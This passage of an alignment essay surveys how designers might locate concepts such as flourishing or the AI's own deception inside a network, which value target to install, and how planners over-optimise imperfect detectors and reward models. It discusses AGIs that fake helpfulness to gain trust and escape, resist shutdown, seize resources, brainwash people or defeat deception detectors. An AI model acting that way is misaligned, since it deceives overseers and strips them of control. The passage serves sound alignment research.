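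Subtracting averages can also pick up much that the network doesn't use in its reasoning. For 90 prompts like the one about the spider, the researchers built a direction for the hidden concept from averages and split it into two parts. The first was a combination of up to 25 Jacobian lens directions and accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation. The second was the remainder. Exchanging the first part changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the second. When the researchers also held the first part fixed later in the network, the figure for the second fell to 6%. An engineer who attached a high value to the whole direction might therefore be attaching it mostly to the part that has little effect on the answer.

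In its basic form, the Jacobian lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary. "Human flourishing" takes at least two, though the researchers also describe extensions for longer phrases. The lens also starts from what a model might say. A brain-like AGI might think about people's lives in ways it never puts into words, and those would be harder to find with the lens.

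### From "Alice is deceiving" to "I am deceiving"

In the cases so far, the designers could tell which examples involved the concept, but they can't do this for some of the concepts they would most like to find. In Byrnes's first-person problem, for example, an AGI that dislikes Alice deceiving Bob may not mind deceiving Bob itself.

An AGI could understand well why Alice's deception is bad, and notice that it resembles Alice, without concluding that its own deception is bad. One reader asked why it wouldn't draw that conclusion, but it can consistently believe that Alice shouldn't deceive Bob and that it should. Similarly, a chess player wants to take her opponent's queen without wanting to lose her own. An AGI that wanted to follow human norms would treat the rule against Alice's behaviour as some evidence about how it should behave, but its designers would first have to make it want to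 follow those norms.

They could look for the first-person concept by contrast, as they did with the phrase and the village. They would need recordings from four kinds of situation:

- someone else deceives
- someone else is honest
- the AGI is honest
- the AGI deceives

Subtracting the second from the first gives what deception looks like in others, and subtracting the third from the fourth gives what it looks like in the AGI. Any difference between these two results should have something to do with the AGI's own role.

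The first two kinds of recording are easy to collect, but the other two require designers to know when the AGI is being honest, which is what they wanted the detector for. Sincere helpfulness poses the same problem. Byrnes says that without very good interpretability, the only way to find this concept is to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful and mark the neurons that are active. But an AGI that helps in order to gain its supervisors' trust and then escape behaves the same way. Designers who label a thousand of its good deeds may end up with a detector for pleasing people who are watching. Flourishing is easier in this respect because an AGI can learn it by watching others, which is one reason Byrnes used it as his example.

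Recent deception detectors mostly read a model's representation of someone else's deception rather than its own. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents that used tools under pressure. The agents ran on Google's Gemini, but the probes read the activity of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records. A probe for falsification achieved an AUROC of 0.979. At a false-alarm rate of 2% on neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

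GLM was in the position of an AGI watching Alice. It represented another system's deception, and the labels came from judgments of what that system had done. The result is good evidence that a network can contain a readable pattern for falsification by someone else, but it doesn't show that the same pattern would be active if GLM were falsifying something itself.

Labels are still in doubt when the examples are recordings of a model's own apparent deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that it is often unclear whether the examples in existing tests show strategic deception or some other behaviour that misleads people. A model that understood its situation might also try to defeat the detector.

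In the discussion of the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that interpretability could be most valuable in cases like this. He gave the example of two models, one that tells people what it thinks is correct and one that tells them what *they* think is correct. The two give the same answers wherever people are right. Even if no data can distinguish the two mechanisms, researchers might still be able to do so by looking inside the models.

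Marks and colleagues had done something similar with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They inspected its features and removed those related to gender, which reduced the problem without any labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text later proved to work well too, so Marks now thinks the task was easier than he had believed. Another participant doubted that the problem would come up in practice if developers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. That seems plausible for factual questions, where people can look for cases in which the human is known to be wrong, but less so for sincerity, where the informative cases are those in which the AGI is confident that nobody will ever find out.

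Another way to get first-person labels is to train a model to misbehave, so that researchers know in advance what it is doing. The Claude experiments include two such models. In one that was disposed to write malicious code, the Jacobian lens found "secretly" and "trick". In another, trained to exploit biases in the models that score its answers, the lens found "reward" and "bias". Deliberately trained misbehaviour may not look like misbehaviour that a system develops by itself. The word "trick" also doesn't specify who is tricking whom, and the researchers could interpret it because they already knew how the model had been trained to behave.

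A network also seems able to acquire something like a point of view. After training turned a raw language model into an assistant, its reactions to a message, such as concern for the user, appeared while it was still reading the message. When the researchers began a reply that went against the model's preferences, the lens showed the word "BUT".

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even without being interrupted. Words like "honest" and "integrity" had become active in the relevant situations, and suppressing them undid most of the improvement. This shows a concept of honesty affecting the model's conduct, which is what the designers of an AGI would want. But the effect came from training the model in what to say, and nobody had to find the concept first.

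A reader of Byrnes's series pointed out that designers have another advantage over evolution, because they could repeatedly pause, test and modify an AGI while it was learning, which was never possible with a child's brain during evolution. Designers would still need a way to recognise the AGI's concept of itself, and no experiment has yet shown how to do that reliably.

### Does the network have the concept at all?

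Both formulas return a direction for any set of examples. If designers compared videos uploaded on Tuesdays with videos uploaded on other days, the averages would still differ slightly. Finding a *w* for flourishing therefore doesn't prove that the network has a concept of it.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth's proposal relies on, gives a reason to expect the network to contain the intended concept. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone who wants to know how hard it will push on a piston needs only a few summary quantities, such as temperature and density. The other details don't matter at a distance. Any learner with limited memory has good reason to keep such summaries and discard the rest, so different learners in the same world should end up with many of the same concepts. The hypothesis is most useful to AGI designers if these shared concepts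 include the ones people use, and flourishing in particular.

Some evidence supports the first part. Networks with different designs and training data often learn similar patterns. Image-processing networks tend to develop detectors for edges, then shapes, then more complex things, much as the human visual system does.

The Claude experiments found a kind of convergence within a single model, which used a concept shared between languages, rather than a separate one for each, for at least part of a task. When the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English word "big" was active at intermediate layers. When the researchers replaced "big" with "long", the model's answer changed to the Chinese word for "long".

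Language models are a rather easy test, however, because they learn from human writing, which already divides the world into human concepts. They will tend to agree, as two students who have read the same textbook do. A brain-like AGI would also learn from human writing, so it would probably have some concept of human flourishing, whether or not an entirely independent learner would form one.

The evidence against comes mostly from sparse autoencoders. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose stated their result in the title of their 2026 paper, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. Smith and colleagues say that current autoencoders are far from finding a definitive set of "true concepts" inside a model, and are unsure whether such a set exists.

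Disagreement between the tools is stronger evidence against the tools than against the hypothesis. Two estate agents may work in the same city and still draw a neighbourhood's boundaries differently. But designers would have to rely on such tools, so a disagreement between them could lead to different values in the AGI.

The success of the harmful-intent probe doesn't settle the question either. Smith and colleagues offer two of several possible explanations. The model might have a concept of harmful intent that the autoencoder failed to learn. Or it might have no such concept, and the probe might have combined many other concepts, such as violence and profanity, into a substitute.

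The difference between the intended concept and a close substitute may not matter much for a trained detector, since a good enough substitute can still supply a reward. It matters more when setting a concept's value directly. Byrnes thinks his plan needs an atomic concept, meaning a single entry in the world model. He rejected a reader's more elaborate utilitarian goal partly because it would take several steps of thought to put together.

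Flourishing may also be a hard case for the hypothesis. Temperature is a good summary because of how molecules behave, but what belongs in a summary of how well a life is going depends partly on what people care about. People who agree about which things are trees may disagree about whether a hermit or a workaholic is flourishing. Even a shared concept might not cover radically new situations. A modest first test would be to train several networks from different random starting points, find "human flourishing" in each by the same method, and compare how they score the hermit and the workaholic.

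## Which concept should carry the value?

Byrnes used human flourishing as the example in his 2023 plan, but he considers the best target an open question and says it needn't be just one thing. Other people have proposed at least five alternatives.

One candidate is *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky's term for roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Another is being *corrigible* and helpful. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down and, in the broader sense many researchers use, keeps them informed and in control. An AGI could also just want to follow instructions. It could value the welfare of all sentient beings. Or it could care only about a narrow task, such as designing a better solar cell.

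Designers can install a value more easily if the concept is a single unit in the world model and has clear examples. They also have to find the concept without simply trusting the system's good behaviour, and be happy with what a powerful system devoted to that concept would do. None of the six candidates clearly passes all four tests.

| Target | Single unit? | Clear examples? | Can designers find it without trusting the system's behaviour? | What a devoted system might do |
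|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human flourishing | Probably | Many | Probably, from films and writing about people | Remake the world to fit its idea of a good life |
| CEV | Perhaps only as a philosophical term | None | They could find the term, but perhaps not the thing | Overrule what people want now |
| Being corrigible and helpful | Disputed | Many helpful acts, few known motives | Not without very good interpretability | Leave people in charge, if it understood what that meant |
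| Following instructions | Perhaps | Many | They can check obedience, but not the reason for it | Serve whoever gives the instructions |
| Welfare of all sentient beings | Not in its careful versions | Clear for dogs, unclear for flies | Partly | Replace people with whatever feels the most pleasure |
| A better solar cell | Probably | Many | Yes, by measuring power output | Seize laboratories and resist shutdown |

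### Ideas that are hard to attach a value to

Byrnes prefers flourishing to CEV because he can recognise it in plausible real situations. If someone described a future to him, he would have no idea whether it matched CEV. He mostly associates CEV with philosophical blog posts and thought experiments. An AGI that had learned about CEV from the internet might have the same associations, so attaching a high value to the concept might do little more than make the AGI like philosophical blog posts.

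Byrnes rejected the utilitarian goal of increasing the total subjective utility of all sentient beings, weighted by how conscious each one is, because it was too complicated. In his averaging model of valence, a composite idea like this has no valence of its own to edit. As a toy example, suppose designers give a valence of 10 to each of "more", "conscious beings" and "pleasure", and 0 to everything else. If the AGI gives equal weight to "more", "conscious beings" and "factory farms", the thought of more conscious beings in factory farms has a valence of about 6.7, the average of 10, 10 and 0.

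A composite idea can become a single unit with practice. An economist can think about inflation without going through a basket of prices each time. But her practice comes from years of watching inflation rise and fall, and nobody has seen an example of CEV.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers what targets designers could give a ruthless optimiser, a system that pursues an outcome with no regard for anything else. He thinks such a target would have to be atomic, concrete, tied to something that gives immediate feedback, or related to people's feelings. He doesn't know how to install a target like "what an idealised version of us would want, if we knew more".

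CEV would raise difficult questions even if designers could install it. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes asks whether long reflection has a definite result, whether a person with unlimited time to reflect would go mad, and how many people would end up with true beliefs. An AGI that was sure of the answers might also refuse correction from people who hadn't finished reflecting.

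Using people's present preferences would avoid some of these questions, but the philosophers Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that this is obviously the right target either. They note that "human preferences" can mean different things, and that some humans are sociopaths and sadists.

Designers who choose the welfare of all sentient beings have to decide which beings count and what is good for them. People disagree about whether flies have feelings that matter, and some start caring about bees after reading a blog post. If welfare means pleasure, the best outcome might be to fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Byrnes would rather have an AGI care about people, and treat animals well to the extent that people want it to. He thinks people mostly want this when it requires no sacrifice from them, but a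 utilitarian would answer that animals most need protection when it does.

### A narrow task

Engineers can measure how much power a solar cell produces, so they don't need a philosophical theory to tell whether an AGI has designed a better one. But a powerful AGI that cared only about solar cells would have reason to take any resources that helped and to stop people from switching it off. Designers would want it to improve the cell without otherwise affecting the world, but that condition is much harder to measure or to find as a single concept.

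Byrnes also objects that a narrow task, such as curing cancer, is useful only if it affects whether an AGI eventually seizes power. He imagines that one team has built brain-like AGI and that others will be able to do the same within a year or two, or perhaps within months. If the first AGI safely cures cancer, he would still ask about the second and the third, because eventually somebody will either build an AGI that seizes power or use one to prevent that.

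Byrnes can't think of a suitable one. Some of his colleagues suggest whole brain emulation, running a copy of a human brain on a computer. If nobody had developed the scanning technology, the AGI might have to invent nanobots to enter a living brain and record trillions of synapses. Byrnes considers this a long shot even for a superintelligence. He also knows of no list of well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would lead to a safe superintelligence.

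This objection depends on his scenario, in which brain-like AGI needs little computing power and attempts to stop its spread have already failed. If governments could restrict the other projects, an AGI that only designed solar cells or cured cancer would be much more attractive.

People could instead ask an AGI for a plan to protect the world. If it ruthlessly pursued their immediate satisfaction with its answer, it would give them a convincing plan, whether or not the plan would work. Experts on AI alignment disagree all the time, so some of them must already find incorrect plans convincing. If the AGI wanted people to be satisfied in the long term, it might take over the world and brainwash them. Byrnes concludes that an AGI needs some sincere honesty or helpfulness.

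### Can approximate helpfulness correct itself?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued for helpfulness in 2017. The AI he describes predicts how happy its overseer would be with each possible action and chooses accordingly. It turns off when she presses the off button simply because she prefers it to.

Suppose the AI plans its user's holidays and wrongly believes that she likes cruises. It can still predict that she would object to being lied to about the price, and that she would want it to understand her tastes better. It therefore accepts corrections, and if it helps to build its successor, it tries to make the successor understand her better than it does. Christiano calls this a broad "basin of attraction", meaning that an AI that starts close enough to being corrigible will become more so. An AI that accepted correction only because it shared her long-term goals would be less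 stable, since a slight difference in goals could turn the two into adversaries.

Byrnes doubts that every kind of error would correct itself. To notice its mistakes, the AI relies on its understanding of what it means for people to want something and of how people communicate, and on its inclination to monitor itself. Any of these might drift. An AI that had become less inclined to check itself, for example, would be less likely to notice the change.

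A toy calculation shows how an AI can keep improving and still end up wrong. Suppose its idea of what its overseer wants starts 8 units from the truth, and her feedback halves the error each month. The error falls from 8 to 4, 2 and 1. Now suppose the AI mistakes politeness for agreement, so that an error of 3 looks to it like no error at all. Each month it halves its distance from 3 instead:

8, 5.5, 4.25, 3.6, …

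It improves every month, but it will never get below 3.

Christiano could accept a lasting error as long as the AI still let people correct it. He wants to get close enough, and thinks recognising an obvious deception is much easier than inventing one. He also expects AIs to get better at predicting people's objections as they become more capable, and thinks researchers will have plenty of evidence about this before the stakes are high. But he concedes that an AI that has learned corrigibility could still fail in situations unlike its training.

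The exceptions an AI makes could be more dangerous than small errors. In one sceptic's story, an AI that helps its supervisor also becomes fond of another person. It decides to always help the supervisor unless he tries to hurt this person. It sees no harm in the exception, since the situation will probably never arise and the supervisor would have to become a very different man. Once the AI makes this exception, it is no longer corrigible, although its behaviour hasn't changed. The sceptic admits that the story is made up and that it treats the AI much like a human, but thinks both are also true of the original argument.

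Another participant in the debate compared corrigibility to a space probe that accepts new software by radio. Its engineers can change its programming language and fix a clumsy choice later. But if they upload software that doesn't work, the probe will stop responding to messages.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) describes the basin as an abstract way of talking about ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, understand its problems and fix them. The AI has to be corrigible for this to work because it might otherwise interfere, but people also have to notice the problems. If people had a perfect measure of corrigibility and trained the AI to score higher on it, they could reasonably expect the AI to become more corrigible. No such measure exists, and an AI's motives are among the hardest things to measure.

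### Helping people and pursuing outcomes

Yudkowsky doubts that a powerful AGI would stay corrigible even if its designers made it corrigible at first. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Byrnes examines this view by distinguishing preferences about future states of the world from other kinds of preference.

An agent that cares only about future states has to rank them consistently or it will waste resources by its own standards. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for each exchange and end up where she started. But an agent with a consistent ranking usually has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't bring about the future it prefers while switched off. It resists changes to its goal for the same reason, as Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* explains.

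Designers might hope to avoid this by making the AI want whatever future its overseer wants. Byrnes points out that such an AI might take the overseer's brain apart to learn exactly what she prefers, create that future without her, and refuse to shut down.

Byrnes thinks an AGI could have both kinds of preference, as people do. A politician can want to win an election and also want to be honest in the interview she is giving now. Byrnes reads Yudkowsky as expecting powerful AGIs to care purely about future states. One argument for this expectation is that when an AGI reflects on its conflicting preferences, the ones about outcomes will override the others. A reader warned that Yudkowsky never quite states this expectation in the discussions Byrnes cites, and might accept that a mixture is possible.

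Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, would avoid the conflict by making corrigibility the AGI's only goal. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, he contrasts this with the older suggestion of an agent that wants to cure cancer and is also corrigible. An agent that wanted to cure cancer would have something to lose if people shut it down. Harms's agent would work on cancer only because people had asked it to. It would see itself as a flawed tool and focus on helping the people in charge fix its flaws, acting cautiously and reporting problems unprompted. He considers this strategy high-risk, and says superintelligence will lead to catastrophe by default.

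Seth Herd favours the simpler aim of following instructions. People wouldn't have to decide in advance what a good future looks like, because they could see what the AGI did and give it new instructions, including to stop. Everyday life also provides many examples of people giving and following instructions. However, an AGI that learned to value *fulfilled instructions* as an outcome might persuade people to give it easy ones. Even an AGI with the right concept would do terrible things if its supervisor told it to.

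Both targets raise the first-person problem, because designers would have to find the AGI's concept of its own sincere helpfulness or obedience. By 2026 Byrnes considered corrigibility strictly worse than his truth-seeking AGI, and harder to achieve. He argues that an AGI that wanted to see itself as helpful in the usual sense would still be sycophantic, because people don't usually think it helpful to keep arguing with someone who wants to agree to disagree.

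Designers may not have to choose between corrigibility and other goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) claims to provide a corrigible version of nearly any goal with no loss of performance. The agent predicts how much reward an action would bring if it could block changes to its goal without losing any reward, and then pursues that predicted reward. In a toy case, an action brings a reward of 10 if nobody changes the agent's goal and 4 if somebody does. An agent pursuing the actual reward would gain 6 by preventing the change, but this agent scores the action at 10 either way, so it has nothing to gain by preventing it.

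The method is easier to apply to a reward function than to a value designers set by hand, and the designers would still have to choose the goal.

One reader of Byrnes's *Notes* suggested that the goal would matter much less if the AGI disliked risk. A risk-averse AGI would prefer a modest, certain payment to a gamble on ruling the world, so people could pay it to cooperate. Byrnes replied with an example in which a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and fails disastrously otherwise. If the AGI instead gives honest advice on stopping a rogue superintelligence and people ignore it, the result is just as disastrous, so honesty is the better choice for the AGI only if it has more than a 50% chance of working. Flattering advice might bring a small but certain payment, so risk aversion could encourage flattery as well as discourage rebellion.

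### Is there such a thing as manipulation?

A corrigible AGI mustn't manipulate the people who are supposed to correct it. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that people's idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of how choices come about.

Suppose Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. We say that Bob manipulated him, because we trace the event back to Bob's will and stop there. On Byrnes's account, we treat a person's free will as something that causes events but has no causes itself. We then think of an empowered person as someone whose free will is carried out, and of a helpful assistant as one who makes more events result from the supervisor's will and fewer from anyone else's.

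The concept of manipulation is simple as long as we can separate a person's own choices from choices with outside causes. But what people want has causes, including hormones, upbringing and conversations. When someone explains that an empty stomach released a hormone that made you want lunch, the desire can seem a little less your own. Byrnes expects that an AGI able to predict people in detail would increasingly see them as it sees any other system that responds to its surroundings. It might then have no use for this concept of manipulation.

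He looked for a definition that would avoid this problem and didn't find one. Harms had proposed, as a stopgap, penalising an AI for any change in people's values compared with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Byrnes objected that even true information can change what someone wants, though he later said he might have overstated this. An AI could instead give people information without caring what they concluded. But Byrnes wants an AGI to explain unfamiliar dangers, and he doubts it could do this well without caring whether people understood.

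Jacob Cannell is more optimistic. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), he argues that many human values derive from empowerment, roughly the ability to influence one's own future, with exceptions such as sexual attraction and love. If he is right, an AGI could serve people's values by giving them more power over their lives, without a list of everything they care about. A common formal measure of empowerment is based on how many distinct outcomes a person can bring about. Someone who can reliably choose among eight has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If an AI brainwashes her into loving paperclips but leaves the eight options in place, she still has 3 bits, so the measure doesn't reflect the change in her values.

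Cannell acknowledges that desires can be manipulated but expects that powerful AIs will have to solve this problem for themselves. Byrnes doubts that an AI's solution would help people. An AGI that wants paperclips would protect that goal from manipulation just to get more paperclips. People, however, often don't know what they want in the long run, and when they object to manipulation, they are partly expressing a preference about how they find out what they want.

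One reader thought every general intelligence would need something like corrigibility internally, because a mind solves large problems by breaking them into smaller ones and couldn't function if the part working on one problem kept taking over the others. Another reader added that a person who needs to buy food might tie a string around her finger as a reminder, but would never think of making herself vomit to be hungrier in the shop. Byrnes replied that when people work on a smaller goal, the larger one stays in the background and the value function keeps responding to it. He thought an AI should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind in the same way, which is already the obvious plan. An AGI and its supervisor also don't share a value function, as the parts of one mind do.

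Corrigibility could still be a useful target even if Byrnes's argument is right. He notes that the moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, but that this illusion wouldn't stop him from calculating its orbit at NASA. People have achieved a great deal while believing in free will, and a young AGI might also accomplish a lot with the same intuitions. But people who become skilled at changing others' minds tend to call it inspiration or leadership rather than manipulation, and Byrnes worries that as an AGI got better at predicting people, it would rely less on those intuitions and more on its detailed model of people.

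Designers can't entirely avoid the problem by choosing human flourishing instead. Most people would say that a flourishing person lives by her own choices, so an AGI would still need some idea of which choices were her own.

### One target or several

An AGI with several values might reject a plan that scores well on only one of them. If it valued flourishing, honesty and human control, for example, it might refuse to sedate everybody even if sedation fit its concept of flourishing. Suppose each of the three concepts wrongly passes 10% of harmful plans. If their errors are independent, only 0.1% of harmful plans will pass all three. But the AGI learns all three concepts in the same world model, and designers may use similar methods to find them, so their errors will probably overlap. If the same 5% of harmful plans pass all three, adding more checks of the same kind won't bring the figure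 below 5%.

Several values may also conflict. Byrnes imagines an AGI that wants people to feel pleasure and also wants to follow social norms. It might shift the norms a little at a time until it reached a world of hedonium, without ever breaking one. He replies that an AGI with the foresight to do this should notice the pattern, and that its respect for people's wishes would weigh against the plan. It could care about its own conduct and the distant future as parts of one story about the kind of influence it has on the world.

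He also argues that a desire for people's pleasure should be useful without taking over at some intermediate strength, since it overwhelms everything else if it is strong enough and does nothing if it is weak enough. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive, because a system that always follows its strongest desire might go straight from ignoring people's pleasure to pursuing nothing else.

Harms's single goal wouldn't need this balance, but nothing else in the system would restrain it if the designers chose the wrong concept. With several goals, one could make up for a mistake in another, provided the designers identified at least one correctly and gave it enough weight.

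## What does a planner do with an imperfect concept detector?

People test a concept detector on a sample of plans, but a planner searches for the plan that scores highest. If the detector makes a huge mistake on one plan in a million, testers who check a thousand plans will almost certainly miss it. A planner that considers a billion plans will find about a thousand such mistakes, and many of them may be among the highest-scoring plans. A detector for human flourishing could therefore do very well in the laboratory and still cause a powerful AGI to choose a very bad plan.

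### Why the winning plan is often a strange one

Bill Hibbard, an early writer on AI safety, suggested giving AIs the goal of making people smile, learned from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently powerful AI would fill all the space it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. It would make each smile as small as possible to fit in more of them, and the smallest thing that still counts as a smile looks nothing like the people in the pictures.

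The *edge instantiation* article describes Yudkowsky's idea that strong optimisation tends to satisfy a goal through extreme cases that nobody intended. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a general reason to expect this. When a system maximises some features of an outcome, it tends to push the features its goal leaves out to extremes.

Suppose an AGI has 12 units of resources to divide between people's health, friendship and freedom, and the true quality of their lives is the product of the three. The best plan gives 4 units to each, for a quality of 64. If the detector ignores freedom and multiplies health by friendship, the AGI will give 6 units to each of those and none to freedom. Compared with the best plan, this raises the detector's score from 16 to 36 but lowers the true quality from 64 to 0.

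If designers forbid one bad plan, the planner may just find another. In one of the article's stories, an agent has to fill a cauldron and floods the whole workplace, because more water scores higher. When its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it uses its 50 kilograms to build other agents, which flood the workplace. A weaker agent might have given no warning of the problem. For example, an AI meant to make people smile would do so as its designers intended if it could only tell jokes.

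Byrnes describes two ways this could happen with human flourishing. The AGI might take over the world and stop society from ever changing, because its concept comes from the lives people lead now and any change would make the match worse. It might prevent people from enhancing themselves with technology, since "transhuman flourishing" isn't quite human flourishing. Or it might wipe people out and run an endless, modified game of *The Sims*. Byrnes doesn't think the game would match flourishing well, but it would only have to match better than anything the AGI could achieve with real people. He offers these as examples of what might go wrong and says things might also turn out fine.

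An AGI clever enough to do this would know that its designers would be appalled. But that knowledge is part of its world model, and it affects which plan the AGI chooses only if the value function gives it some weight.

### How much of a high score is real?

We can estimate the damage with a simple model in which a plan's score is its true value, by the designers' standards, plus an error:

*s* = *v* + *e*.

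Suppose that across all the plans the AGI might consider, *v* and *e* are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected true value of a plan with score *s* is then

E[*v* | *s*] = *s* × Var(*v*) / (Var(*v*) + Var(*e*)) = *s*/2.

This is a special case of a formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A plan with a score of 6 most likely has a true value of 3 and an error of 3. A true value of 6 with no error and a true value of 0 with an error of 6 are each about 8,000 times less likely, because extreme values of a normal distribution are so rare.

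In a toy search over a million plans, the top-scoring plan scores about 6.9 on average, but its true value is only about 3.4. A perfect detector would have found a plan worth about 4.9. Still, a plan worth 3.4 is better than 99.9% of the plans the AGI considered, and searching more plans would lead to a better one. If real detectors were like this, their errors would waste some of the AGI's effort but wouldn't make it dangerous.

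### When a few errors are enormous

The reassuring result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In a normal distribution, an error above 5 is less than 1% as common as an error above 4. In a heavy-tailed distribution, large errors thin out much more slowly. Formally, a distribution is heavy-tailed if

e^(*tx*) × P(error > *x*) → ∞ as *x* → ∞, for every *t* > 0,

which means that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential function. Financial returns are a familiar example, since a few days of trading can matter more than years of ordinary ones.

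As another toy example, suppose the error exceeds *x* in one plan out of *x*³, so one plan in a thousand has an error above 10 and one in a million has an error above 100. The true values are still normally distributed. The table compares the top-scoring plan under the two kinds of error.

| Plans searched | Best score, normal errors | Its expected true value | Best score, heavy-tailed errors | Its expected true value |
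|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 4.6 | 2.3 | about 10 | 0.4 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 3.4 | about 100 | 0.04 |
| 1 billion | 8.6 | 4.3 | about 1,000 | 0.004 |

With heavy-tailed errors, searching harder makes the result worse. No plan has a true value near 100, so a plan that wins with that score must have an enormous error. Its true value hardly affects whether it wins, so that value is on average about the same as that of a plan picked at random.

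Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of plans that score above a threshold returns to the average for all plans as the threshold rises. If the tail of the error falls off faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

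Returning to the average can be worse than wasted effort, depending on what an average plan is. A chatbot's average plan might be a dull answer, but a superintelligence's might be to rearrange the world arbitrarily and with great competence.

Both results assume that a detector's errors are independent of how good the plans are, and Kwa and colleagues say this seems to be false in practice. Without that assumption, even light-tailed errors can do a lot of damage. In one of their examples, the detector is exactly right about very good plans (true value above 1) and very bad ones (below −1). For the ordinary plans in between, its errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 4, so it isn't biased for or against any kind of plan.

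Among a million plans, the best is worth about 4.9, and the detector scores it correctly. But the detector will overrate some ordinary plan so much that it scores nearly 10. The planner will choose that plan, although its true value is at most 1, and searching a billion plans wouldn't help.

A detector of flourishing could easily have errors of this sort. Its designers can label thriving villages and famines, so it should score both accurately. It will be least reliable on plans that resemble nothing in its training data, and one of those could get the highest score simply because the detector's errors on them vary so much. For example, smiling faces usually belong to happy people today, but they wouldn't if an AGI had built more smiling dummies than there are people.

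### What happens when we optimise against a learned score

The closest thing to a test involves reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers then use the predictions as reward for a language model, much as designers might use a flourishing detector's output.

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far this can go before it does harm. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by generating *n* answers and keeping the highest-scoring one.

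The true score rose at first and later fell, while the learned score kept rising. For picking the best of *n* answers, the true score closely followed

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d*² = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Here *d*² is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the selected answers differ from the model's usual ones. The constant *α* measures how quickly optimisation helps at the start, and *β* measures how quickly it begins to do damage. The true score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then confirmed that it also worked for values up to 60,000.

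Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors the true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues think optimisation produces text unlike anything the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length stops helping.

Kwa and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by testing two open reward models for heavy tails. They scored tens of thousands of texts, then used an algorithm to search for text with an unusually high score. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, so they suspect that the fall in true value happens because errors and true value aren't independent. They couldn't rule out heavy tails, because their search covered very few of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts.

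Bigger reward models and more data both made the fall less severe in the 2022 experiments. A bigger language model didn't make the fall worse, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who fears that a smarter system will automatically exploit its detector more. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model. They also point out that none of their models could deliberately manipulate the score, and that the trends might not hold for a model that could.

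Over-optimisation also occurs when developers train on people's preferences directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same type of curve describes the results. Collecting new judgments during training helps, though less each time. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the training into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, gives a benefit proportional to log *k*. Going from two rounds to four would therefore help only as much as going from one to two. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains.

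The most recent measurements come from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their truth was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and they trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each amount of data, they picked the best of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest true score they could reach. Their theory, which the results fit well, has this score growing roughly in proportion to

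√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Searching harder raises *K*, but this stops helping once *K* passes log *M*, because the data contain too little information to tell the best answers apart.

To double the achievable true score, designers would have to make log *M* four times as large, so if they had started with 1,000 comparisons, they would need about a trillion. The square root of log *M* fitted the results much better than *M* or its square root did. For the smallest model, though, it was not clearly better than plain log *M*, which would mean a million comparisons were enough. Either way, the returns on labelling diminish steeply. The pattern held when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

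Aouad and colleagues compare the task to choosing among a series of normally distributed numbers using noisy comparisons, which closely resembles the toy search over a million plans. But they found the highest true score by checking the true scores directly. The designers of a detector for flourishing would not know where the true score peaked, and an AGI that searched past that peak would see the detector's score keep rising.

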